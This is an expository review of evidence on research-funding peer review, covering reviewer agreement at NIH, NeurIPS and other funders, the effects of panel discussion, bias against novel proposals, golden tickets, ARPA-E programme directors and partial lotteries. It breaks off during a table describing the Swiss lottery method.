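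The NIH results don't prove that peer review is close to random, although people often cite them as proof. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed why in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. Every application in the 2018 study came from a project that NIH eventually funded, although for some of them the reviewers read an earlier version that NIH had turned down. The sample therefore had no hopeless proposals for the reviewers to agree about. The same is true of Forscher and colleagues' sample.

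Erosheva and colleagues used all 72 applications from three rounds of a biomedical programme. Three reviewers scored each application without discussion. Over the whole pool, r was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the applications by average score and recalculated r for only the top two, the top three, and so on. Among small groups of top applications, r was low and sometimes exactly zero. Restricting the range to top applications hides agreement, just as it hides a panel's power to predict results, because V shrinks while E stays about the same. With so few proposals, the usual estimation method can also easily return zero when the true value is positive.

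The value of r depends heavily on the pool of applications, as one of the Norwegian funders illustrates. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam gave the closest scores of the four groups, typically about half a point from their average on a seven-point scale. Yet the foundation had the lowest r, 0.18, because its applications all received similar scores, and reviewers who are within half a point of one another can still rank such applications differently. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a well-known exception in the literature, reports very high agreement among experts scoring proposals for European Union fellowships and training, possibly because it measured agreement in absolute points and most of the proposals scored well.

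Erosheva and colleagues' reply is a good defence of peer review as a way to screen out weak proposals, but it is less help to a funder who has money for one proposal in ten and must choose mostly among good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is chance, since two reviewers who reject most of what they read will often reject the same application. But the funder still has a problem if reviewers agree mostly about proposals that had no chance of being funded.

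Reviewers might do better if the funder asked them to compare only the best proposals. Erosheva and colleagues suggest separating this task from scoring the full range of proposals, because scores from the full range don't show how well reviewers could distinguish among the best. The Alignment Project's two-stage review separates the tasks in roughly this way, but nobody has published a comparison of two independent panels at its second stage.

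### Two committees at NeurIPS

The large experiments on reviewer agreement that are closest to AI research took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had accepted the same number at random. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (50.6%), compared with 77% if both committees had chosen at random.

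The committees agreed less when they were more selective. Each also chose about 3% of the papers for talks. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common, which is barely better than chance. They considered more than quality, such as whether a paper would interest a broad audience, so they might have disagreed less under a strict cutoff on scores. But a funder that accepts fewer than one application in ten should expect its selections to be less stable than the NeurIPS programme.

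Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split each of the 2014 scores into three parts: one common to all reviewers of the paper, one for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and one for that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for leniency, half of the variation was subjective, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper.

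That figure is probably too optimistic. Cortes and Lawrence consider it consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but the 0.55 is a correlation between averages of at least three reviewers. If the correlation between individual reviewers were 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict a correlation of at least 0.75 between the committees. With three reviewers per committee, 0.55 implies a correlation of about 0.29 between individuals. In 2021 the committees' correlation was 0.59 with about four reviewers each, which implies 0.26. The gap probably arises because reviewers on the same committee influence one another, and a model fitted to one committee's scores counts their shared opinion as the paper's quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) raises this problem, using nine years of reviews from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Its model attributes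 38–58% of the variation in scores to the paper, and it overstates consistency when checked against the 2021 experiment.

On this interpretation, NeurIPS reviewers agree with one another about as much as grant reviewers do, even though NeurIPS reviewers have a finished paper to read. The table puts the studies on a common scale. Asterisks mark values converted with the formula above.

| Study | What reviewers scored | Reliability of one review (r) |
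|---|---|---|
| Cole, Cole and Simon | NSF proposals | about 0.3* |
| Fogelholm and colleagues | Finnish medical proposals | 0.23 |
| Jerrim and de Vries | British social-science proposals | 0.2 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Proposals to four Norwegian funders | 0.18–0.29 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | All applications to one US biomedical programme | 0.37–0.43 |
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH applications from projects later funded | about 0.08* |
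| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Finished machine-learning papers | about 0.26* |

### What discussion does

Panels meet partly to sort out disagreements like these. To test whether meetings help, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, filmed four panels assessing applications from the same pool of 25. The panels had 42 experienced NIH reviewers in total and followed NIH's usual procedure.

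The slide set *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers who use alpha generally want at least 0.8. Before the meetings, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.084. Afterwards it was 0.665 within panels but −0.052 between panels. So the members of each of the four panels came close to a consensus, but the panels agreed with one another no more than they would by chance.

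The panels' average scores had agreed slightly better before the reviewers met (0.231). One application, which the researchers call "Molloy", started with an average of 3.0 in two panels, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). In one panel, the three reviewers announced final scores of 4. After the chair remarked that the concerns were pretty serious and that 4 was a very high score, all three changed to 5, while the other panel stayed at 3.

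It's less clear that discussion reduces agreement between panels. Only 12 applications were reviewed by more than one panel, the difference was of borderline statistical significance, and all 12 were among the better applications, where Erosheva and colleagues would expect agreement to look poor anyway. It's safer to conclude that discussion doesn't improve agreement much, as Fogelholm and colleagues also did from their two Finnish panels. Discussion may also affect the final decision less than panelists think. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it changes whether a proposal is funded in only 10–13% of cases.

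A funder can't treat agreement at the end of a meeting as a sign that the panel got the answer right. The scores are no longer independent by then, so the Spearman–Brown formula doesn't apply to them. To measure reliability, a funder needs to keep the preliminary scores.

### Agreement and validity

Low agreement limits how well scores can predict anything. The correlation between an average score and any outcome can't exceed the square root of the average score's reliability. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43, so its correlation with an outcome can be at most about 0.65. Forscher and colleagues estimate a reliability of only 0.2 for the average of three NIH reviewers, which lowers the limit to about 0.45.

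These ceilings are well above the corrected correlation between NIH percentiles and citations in the previous section. That correlation was about 0.19, though the estimate is shaky. Dividing it by the two ceilings gives 0.29 and 0.42, roughly the correlations that a panel of unlimited size would have had. Recruiting many more reviewers would help, but even a perfectly stable average of their scores would leave most of the variation in citations unexplained.

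High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their scores are valid. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain. The committees would always agree, but their decisions would be worthless. Cortes and Lawrence add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, some inconsistency may be good, because it stops them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

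NIH reviewers score the applicant separately from the project, and Forscher and colleagues found the applicant score to be the most reliable criterion, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. They suspect that reviewers simply count past papers and grants. Reviewers who do this will agree whether or not the count is a good guide to the proposed project. The significance of the research was among the least reliable criteria, needing 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. A funder could therefore make its panels look more consistent by giving more weight to the CV and less to whether the work matters.

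Cortes and Lawrence also compared scores with citations seven years later. For the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace to other outlets, those with better scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. The pattern at NIH was the reverse, with scores most informative at the very top.

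### Why reviewers disagree

A low r doesn't reveal why the reviewers differ, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some reviewers score more harshly than others, so one reviewer's 4 may mean the same as another's 6. A funder can correct for this if each reviewer scores enough proposals, but the correction won't reduce disagreement much. General leniency accounted for about 9% of the variance at NeurIPS, and removing it from the Norwegian data would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. A subtler difference in how reviewers use the scale is harder to correct. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a researcher from the 25-application study who was surprised that reviewers were consistent with themselves but had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

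Another part of the disagreement is noise, since the same reviewer might have given a different score or noticed a different flaw on another day. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks the 2021 NeurIPS reviews into individual claims and estimates that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of suitable reviewers would raise. Only a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee. The reviewed papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against them, though Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge this and had only the final versions, which researchers may have corrected in response to the reviews. More reviewers, or more time for each, should reduce this kind of disagreement.

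Reviewers also know different things. The area chairs who ran the 2021 committees described cases in which one committee found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other missed. If one reviewer in four finds a fatal error in a proof, the panel should check the error instead of averaging the scores. Meetings are most useful for this kind of check.

Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among external experts than among other reviewers, though they had predicted that more specialised reviewers would agree more. Experts may notice more to argue about, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

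The last source of disagreement is reviewers' values, meaning what they think research is for and which problems they consider important. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chair described the paper as borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Most chairs who saw a real disagreement therefore kept their view after reading the opposing reviews. Area chairs are invested in their decisions, so some of this may be stubbornness.

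The conference's survey of researchers who had submitted papers provides better evidence. About a third of the time, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better. They knew the work as well as anyone, so missed flaws or a lack of expertise probably don't explain the disagreement.

Adding reviewers doesn't settle a dispute of this kind. Sixteen reviewers estimate the average opinion in the group the funder recruits from more precisely than four do, but that average will still be wrong if the reviewers share a mistaken shortcut or belong to the same school. The sceptic and the enthusiast in the earlier example differed by a factor of fifteen over whether a theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems. On a larger panel, each would have allies, and the average would depend on how many from each side the funder had invited.

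## How reviewers treat unfamiliar and risky proposals

Adding reviewers evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if they all mark down the same kind of work. This is a particular worry in alignment theory, where a useful proposal may look strange to most of the people qualified to review it.

Reviewers seem to lean against very novel or risky proposals, but not against novel papers on completed research. A popular remedy is to let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel, but the closest available test had discouraging results.

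### Reviewers assigned at random

It's hard to show that reviewers are biased when nobody knows how good a proposal is. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, addressed this problem by assigning reviewers to proposals at random. They worked with a US medical school offering seed funding for endocrine disease research. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 of the 150 short proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

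Only some of the reviewers had published on endocrine disease. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the standard subject terms on the reviewer's papers with the terms a librarian gave the proposal. The closest reviewers scored the same proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones (the estimates run from 0.86 to 1.10, and the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6), so expertise did more than make scores less noisy. Wang cites this experiment as showing that reviewers mark down work far from their own expertise, but the result was the opposite.

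Boudreau and colleagues think a proposal's merits are easy to see, while its flaws take expertise to spot. They doubt that reviewers were marking down their rivals, because scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own field, with no sharp drop for direct competitors. By contrast, a study by Li that they mention found that NIH committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together, so favouritism was easier.

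A funder that sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists may put the ones that specialists read at a disadvantage. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked 150 proposals using only the scores of the reviewers whose expertise was closest to each one, instead of all reviewers' scores, proposals moved by an average of 32 places. If the two rankings had been unrelated, the average would have been about 50.

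One study measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers' scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on expertise because researchers cannot assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the applicant's publication record, the topic and features such as the proposal's length, but they acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. They also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, which is evidence against using disagreement to find novel work.

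### Criticism carries more weight than praise

Panels may become more cautious when their members compare scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two real funding competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal, then saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own.

Evaluators who were shown scores lower than their own reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, on scales of eight or nine points. Those who were shown higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. Both figures are relative to evaluators who saw scores in line with their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores also wrote more about specific weaknesses in the proposal.

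Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 3 and 7, for an average of 5, and then see each other's scores. If they respond like Lane and colleagues' evaluators, their scores move to 3.45 and 6.24, and the average drops to about 4.85. A proposal that got two 5s stays at 5. The divisive proposal loses about 0.15 points without anyone learning anything new about it, which could matter near a funding cutoff.

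The true gap may be smaller. An evaluator who gives the lowest possible score can't see a lower one, so only evaluators with middling scores could have seen either lower or higher scores. Among them, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, a difference about as large as the standard error on either figure. Adjusting for the evaluator's original score widens the gap to 0.66 against 0.50.

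Other evidence suggests that reviewers pay more attention to a proposal's risks than to its strengths. In *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers mock comments on proposals and found that the risks described in the comments predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did. Carpenter and colleagues (2015), cited by Wang, studied real panels and found that discussion moved more applications below the likely funding line than above it.

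Short applications may make this worse. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a study of the European Research Council found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias arose mainly in the first round, when panel members saw only a CV and a brief project description. The Alignment Project also based most of its rejections on a short statement.

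### Researchers who change direction

NIH grants run for a few years, after which the researcher can apply to renew them. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether NIH renewed 103,164 R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45% of them.

The study measured a change of direction by how far the subjects of a grant's papers departed from the researcher's earlier work. NIH renewed the 10% of grants with the largest changes 6.9 percentage points less often than the 10% with the smallest, after adjustment for the researcher's age, citations, past funding and institution. The gap was about the same whether or not the researcher had announced the change in the original proposal, so panels don't seem to have been penalizing researchers for abandoning their plans.

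Azoulay and Greenblatt could not distinguish a rejected renewal from one that nobody applied for, and a researcher who has moved to a new topic might apply for a new grant instead. They think most researchers do seem to apply for renewal, because the share of grants in their sample that NIH renewed in 2015 (35.9%) was close to the success rate of renewal applications that year (34.5%). But these are averages, and researchers who changed topics may have applied for renewal less often.

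Three other measures of risk gave similar results, with gaps of 4.0 to 11.1 points. Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice made in advance, but their measures come from the papers a grant produced. One measure counts a grant as risky if its papers included extreme successes or failures, and a panel that turned down such a grant may have been reacting to the failures. The change-of-direction measure is less open to this objection.

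They also examined whether the penalty was excessive. If NIH had held risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants it renewed should have turned out better than the rest. Patents cited the later papers from riskier grants more often, which fits that explanation. But researchers who changed direction published fewer papers in the next period. A higher average also doesn't show that the risky grants NIH narrowly turned down were better than the safe ones it narrowly accepted.

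### Novel papers fare better than novel proposals

Journal reviewers don't show the same reluctance. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together.

The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Most of the preference came from editors. Reviewers made about the same recommendations for novel and ordinary papers overall, and disagreed with each other no more about the novel ones. Among papers that reviewers liked equally well, editors at *Cell*, a leading biology journal, accepted the most novel 18 percentage points more often than the least novel.

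Novel papers had the largest advantage, 19.9 points, when their references were otherwise mostly familiar combinations, so the ideal submission had one or two unusual links in a reference list that specialists would recognise. Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure novelty only for papers that were eventually published, and about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing from the data. If journals everywhere turned down the strangest papers, those papers wouldn't appear in the sample.

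Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the contrast with grant review using a model by Gross and Bergstrom. An idea is surprising if most experts expect it to be wrong. Results in a finished paper can change their minds, but a grant applicant has no results yet, so even unbiased reviewers will give a surprising proposal a low chance of success. NIH renewals fit this account fairly well. Applicants for renewal have results to show, and Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was more likely to renew grants whose papers used recently introduced combinations of subject terms.

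On this account, finding less prejudiced reviewers wouldn't fix the problem. A funder could instead ask for early results, or accept that it will fund proposals most reviewers expect to fail. Early results may help less in alignment theory, because a proof wouldn't settle doubts about a theorem's assumptions.

### Golden tickets

Funders could also act on disagreement among reviewers by using golden tickets, which let each reviewer choose one proposal that the funder will support even if the rest of the panel would reject it. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used them in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. Neither has published a comparison of the results of golden tickets with those of another selection rule.

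Reviewers would have many chances to use their tickets. Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in one Swiss competition (22%) had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

Supporters of golden tickets argue that averaging scores favours proposals nobody objects to, and that a lone enthusiast may have seen something the others missed. Some scientists also seem to think that an average leaves out relevant information. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice experiment in which biomedical researchers considered how much reviewers disagreed, while funding agencies typically use only the average.

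The enthusiast may also be mistaken. Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus a random error, and the errors follow the same bell curve for every reviewer. Then the average contains all the information about quality that the individual scores do. A proposal with scores of 3, 3 and 9 is as promising as one with three 5s, and giving it a golden ticket rewards a large error. Golden tickets can improve selection only if a reviewer's enthusiasm contains information that the average loses.

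### A test on rejected papers

Wang tested this in September 2026 with papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes the scores of the papers it rejects. The data cover 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 because the scoring scale was different that year.

Wang tested rules for choosing which rejected papers the conference should have added if it had had more room. Each rule ranked a year's rejections and selected the top papers, up to a number equal to 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the papers accepted that year. Wang then measured how often other papers cited the selected ones over about two years, expressed this as a percentile among all of that year's submissions, and compared the result with a random draw from the same rejections.

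The minority support rule, as Wang calls it, was meant to imitate a golden ticket by favoring papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. It ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after subtracting the gap expected from the panel average and the number of reviewers. The table shows the results for the largest budget.

| How the rule chose among rejected papers | Gain over a random draw, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
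|---|---|---|
| Highest panel average | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement (variance of scores) | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Taking the runners-up by average score beat minority support by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Minority support did about as well as a lottery. Wang treated two rules as equivalent if the difference was clearly within five points, and minority support and the lottery met that standard at the 10% budget but not at 5%. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which weakens the claim of equivalence but doesn't affect the 7.75-point gap.

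A separate comparison paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above that year's estimated bar for acceptance. Across 698 pairs with citation data, the difference between papers with and without such a supporter was 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

Real golden tickets would probably do better than a lottery. A reviewer with one ticket would tend to use it on a favourite, which is closer to choosing by the highest single score, and that rule did almost as well as choosing by the average. But its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average, so high scores seem to have helped mainly because papers with one high score tend to have good averages too. A funder could get the same benefit by funding the next proposals in its existing ranking.

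General disagreement among reviewers did 3.02 points better than minority support, even though it also selects papers that one reviewer hated. It did 4.72 points worse than the panel average.

These results may not apply directly to grants, because ICLR's reviewers were judging finished papers. Someone who supports an unusual proposal may be relying on a hunch about results that don't exist yet, and according to Gross and Bergstrom, sceptical colleagues are hardest to persuade in such cases.

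Citations are also an awkward measure of success for a golden ticket, which is meant to catch rare breakthroughs. Wang measured average citation percentiles, and a rule could do poorly on average but still find more breakthroughs. About 30% of the rejected papers also had no usable citation record. Filling in the missing data under three different assumptions didn't change the pattern, but as Wang admits, someone could still believe that the missing papers are the ones a lone supporter was right about.

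Machine learning has many reviewers, and ICLR gave most papers three to five. In a small field, the enthusiast may be the only panel member who can follow the argument. If specialists are usually harsher, as Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest, a 9 from a specialist is better evidence than a 9 from an outsider. Wang's rules treat the two scores alike. An alignment theory funder that wants to try golden tickets could give them only to reviewers who know the area well, then compare the proposals they choose with the next ones in the ranking.

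### Programme directors at ARPA-E

The US energy-research agency ARPA-E gives one person much more discretion than a golden ticket does. Its programme directors are technical experts who serve three-year terms. They read outside reviews and the applicants' replies, then recommend which projects to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The short terms are meant to remove any career reason for choosing safe projects.

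*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) compares directors' funding choices among proposals from 2009 to 2015 with the choices that review scores alone would have produced. About half of the funded projects had scores too low to be funded by score alone. Directors were more likely to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially if at least one reviewer was a strong supporter. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative".

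On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on short-term measures, including publications, patents and signs of commercial interest. Kearney has an interest in ARPA-E's reputation because he is an investor at a firm that backs some companies the agency has funded, but the result isn't surprising. NIH staff also seem to have chosen well on the rare occasions when they overruled panels.

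It's harder to say why the low-scoring projects did as well as the high-scoring ones. The directors may have recognised good proposals that the reviewers undervalued. Or the scores may have contained so little information that ignoring them did no harm, in which case many other ways of choosing would have worked equally well. Directors also manage the projects they select and may give their favourites more help. To tell these explanations apart, ARPA-E would have needed to fund some proposals its directors had turned down.

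## Lotteries among eligible proposals

ARPA-E's directors often went against review scores, and on average the low-scoring projects they chose did as well as the others. If that happened because the scores contained little information, a funder could stop ranking good proposals and use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are eligible and the funder draws the winners from those at random.

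A partial lottery loses little when review scores predict research quality poorly, unless most of the value lies in a few proposals that reviewers can recognise. Most applicants say they put in as much work as before, although saving applicants' time was the largest promised benefit. The trials so far have shown who applies and who wins, but not whether lotteries change the quality of the research.

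### Fang and Casadevall's proposal

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a "modified lottery" for NIH. Reviewers would decide which applications had merit and put those in a pool. If NIH had money for 10% of applications, the pool might contain the top 20–30%. A computer would then draw from the pool until the money ran out. Applicants who weren't drawn could enter the next draw four months later, and each researcher could enter only one application per draw. Reviewers would write critiques only for the applications they rejected, and panels would no longer need to meet to argue over rankings.

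The argument for this scheme has three premises: panels can't rank good proposals, trying to rank them takes a lot of time, and choosing by chance removes some biases.

The evidence from NIH mostly supports the premise about ranking, at least between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. But scores were most informative at the very top, and a lottery among the top 20–30% would treat those few applications the same as the rest. NIH could avoid this by funding the top 2% or 3% outright and allocating the remaining money by lottery.

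Panels spend time on close decisions. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), Adrien Peyrache, a neuroscientist who reviews for Canada's main health research funder, describes discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. But review costs the funder little. Fang and Casadevall put the annual budget of NIH's review office at $110 million, less than 0.4% of NIH's roughly $30 billion. Even if reviewers' time cost several times that, the savings from cutting it wouldn't justify a noticeable drop in research quality, and applicants' time costs much more than reviewers' time.

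A random draw gives every applicant in the pool the same chance, but bias can still affect which applicants reviewers admit to it. Fang and Casadevall cite an analysis in which women were about 7% less likely than men to get funding. Reviewers who underrate women would still keep some of them out of the pool.

### The time applicants waste

Faculty at top US universities spend an average of 19% of their research time preparing proposals, according to a survey cited in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019). The paper uses the economic theory of contests to estimate how much science is lost as a result.

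In Gross and Bergstrom's model, researchers have ideas of varying value, and each decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time, and better ideas are easier to write up well. The funder sees only the proposals. Time spent writing is lost to science, except for a fraction that researchers recover because writing sharpens their ideas. Gross and Bergstrom set this fraction at one third in their examples.

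In the simplest version, panels judge proposals perfectly. Everyone whose idea is good enough to win writes a proposal of the same quality, and everyone else stays out. Competition raises that quality until the winner with the weakest idea gains nothing by applying, because the lost research time is worth as much as the grant. When funding is scarcer, the weakest winning idea is better than before, so the researcher who has it can put more time into the proposal before applying stops being worthwhile, and all the other winners have to do the same.

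The table shows this calculation for a funder that can support 15% of researchers. It uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative assumptions that ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1 and that low values are the most common.

| Rule | Value per funded project | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw lots among the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

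The lottery funds less valuable projects, but its net benefit is higher because applicants waste less effort on proposals. A third of the pool wins, so a place in it is worth a third of a grant, and applicants put in a third of the effort they would if everyone in the pool won. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the waste per award depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, not on how many of them win.

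These numbers don't come from data. Real panels also make mistakes, which reduces the waste in an ordinary competition, because polishing an excellent proposal is less worthwhile if reviewers may not notice. But researchers also want grants for promotion and prestige, which increases the waste. In the model, the waste can exceed the value of the funded science when few applicants win.

When Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of its application form in 2014, researchers spent more time on their applications. This fits the model well and suggests that competition determines how hard people work on a proposal, whatever the length of the form.

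The model also predicts that applicants will spend less time on proposals entered in a lottery, but the evidence is against this. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, cite a survey of applicants to a New Zealand lottery in which 75% said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent preparing. They found much the same in their own survey of applicants to 1000 Ideas, an Austrian programme for risky research. Only 60% of the winners and 48% of the unfunded applicants had known about that lottery when they applied, so some could hardly have responded to it. Gross and Bergstrom's predictions are for long-running competitions, where applicants have had time to learn how much effort is worthwhile. Effort may therefore still fall, but funders shouldn't count on applicants saving time until it does.

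### Proposals that reviewers can't assess

Some people support lotteries more to fund unusual ideas than to save time. Avin (2018) notes in *Mavericks and Lotteries* that three early lottery schemes in New Zealand and Germany aimed to encourage novel research.

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* uses a computer simulation to test whether this could work. The simulation represents a research field as a hilly landscape, where each point is a possible project, nearby points are similar projects, and a point's height is the importance of its result. Researchers who finish a project try to move to the highest neighbouring point, and compete for funding with newcomers who start at random places. Simulated peer review funds the highest projects on offer, but only those within two steps of earlier work, because nobody can assess the others. The lottery picks at random from all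 the candidates.

On landscapes with 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery usually produced more important results over 50 simulated years than peer review did. Reviewers kept sending people to well-explored areas, where earlier discoveries had used up much of the value. Peer review improved as reviewers could see more of the landscape, and reviewers who could see all of it did at least as well as the lottery.

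Avin warns against basing policy on one idealised model, and two of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. Its simulated reviewers never fund a project outside their range, whereas real reviewers only tend to score very novel proposals lower. Every funded project in the model also succeeds, so the lottery never funds one that had no chance of success.

The simulated lottery also has no eligibility threshold. In Fang and Casadevall's scheme, a strange proposal has to get past the reviewers before it can enter the draw. Avin's results therefore better support another rule in the simulation, which Avin calls "triage". It spends half the money on the best projects reviewers can assess and the other half on random draws from those they can't. Triage kept an advantage over peer review even when reviewers could see four or five steps.

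### What a lottery gives up

Suppose a funder has money for a fifth of its proposals. Review scores and the eventual value of the research both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. The average score in the top fifth is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share above it, or 0.28 / 0.2 = 1.40. The average value of those proposals is 1.40 × ρ. Proposals drawn at random from all applicants would have an average value of 0.

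A partial lottery falls in between. Proposals in the top two-fifths have an average score of 0.97, so drawing half of them at random gives an average value of 0.97 × ρ.

| Correlation between score and value (ρ) | Fund the top fifth | Draw lots among the top two-fifths | Draw lots among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0 |

At any correlation, the partial lottery keeps 69% of the gain from ranking. By the same calculation, Fang and Casadevall's scheme would keep 80% if the pool were the top 20% of proposals and 66% if it were the top 30%.

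The corrected NIH correlation, roughly 0.19, is closest to the middle row, where the partial lottery costs about 0.09 standard deviations.

### When a few proposals hold most of the value

How much a loss of 0.09 standard deviations matters depends on how unevenly value is spread across projects. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the average project's value, the loss is less than 2% of that value, and almost any saving of time would justify it. But for citations of the NIH grants in Li and Agha's study, the standard deviation was almost twice the mean, so 0.09 standard deviations is about 17% of the average grant's citations. This figure is rough because it assumes that average citations rise linearly with the score. Still, it shows that even a weak score is worth using when some projects are far more valuable than others.

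If value is extremely concentrated, the overall correlation between review scores and value matters less than how reviewers treat the few most valuable proposals. For example, if a funder can make 20 grants from 100 proposals and two of the proposals hold nearly all the value, a lottery among all 100 gives each of the two a 20% chance of funding. Compared with the lottery, ranking doubles the expected value if reviewers put such proposals in the top fifth 40% of the time, but halves it if they find them odd and put them there only 10% of the time. A funder could hardly tell from its own records which case applied, since most batches of grants would contain at most one such project.

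The evidence for lotteries is mixed. The very best NIH scores helped identify extreme successes, so a lottery that ignored those scores would have funded fewer of them. But the reviewers studied by Boudreau and colleagues gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. If the best ideas are among those, ranking can miss them, and so can a partial lottery if low scores keep them out of the pool.

### Designs

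Most funders that use partial lotteries set a minimum standard, reject proposals below it and give the rest equal chances. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the European Research Council among the users of this design.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only where the ranking is uncertain, using a method that Heyard and colleagues published in 2022. A statistical model uses each proposal's scores to estimate its quality and an interval that reflects how much reviewers differ in their scoring.

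| Proposal | Estimated quality | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 5.0–5.8 |
| B | 4.9 | 4.5–5.3 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.2–5.0 |
| D | 4.4 | 4.0–4.8 |
| E | 4.1 | 3.7–4.5 |

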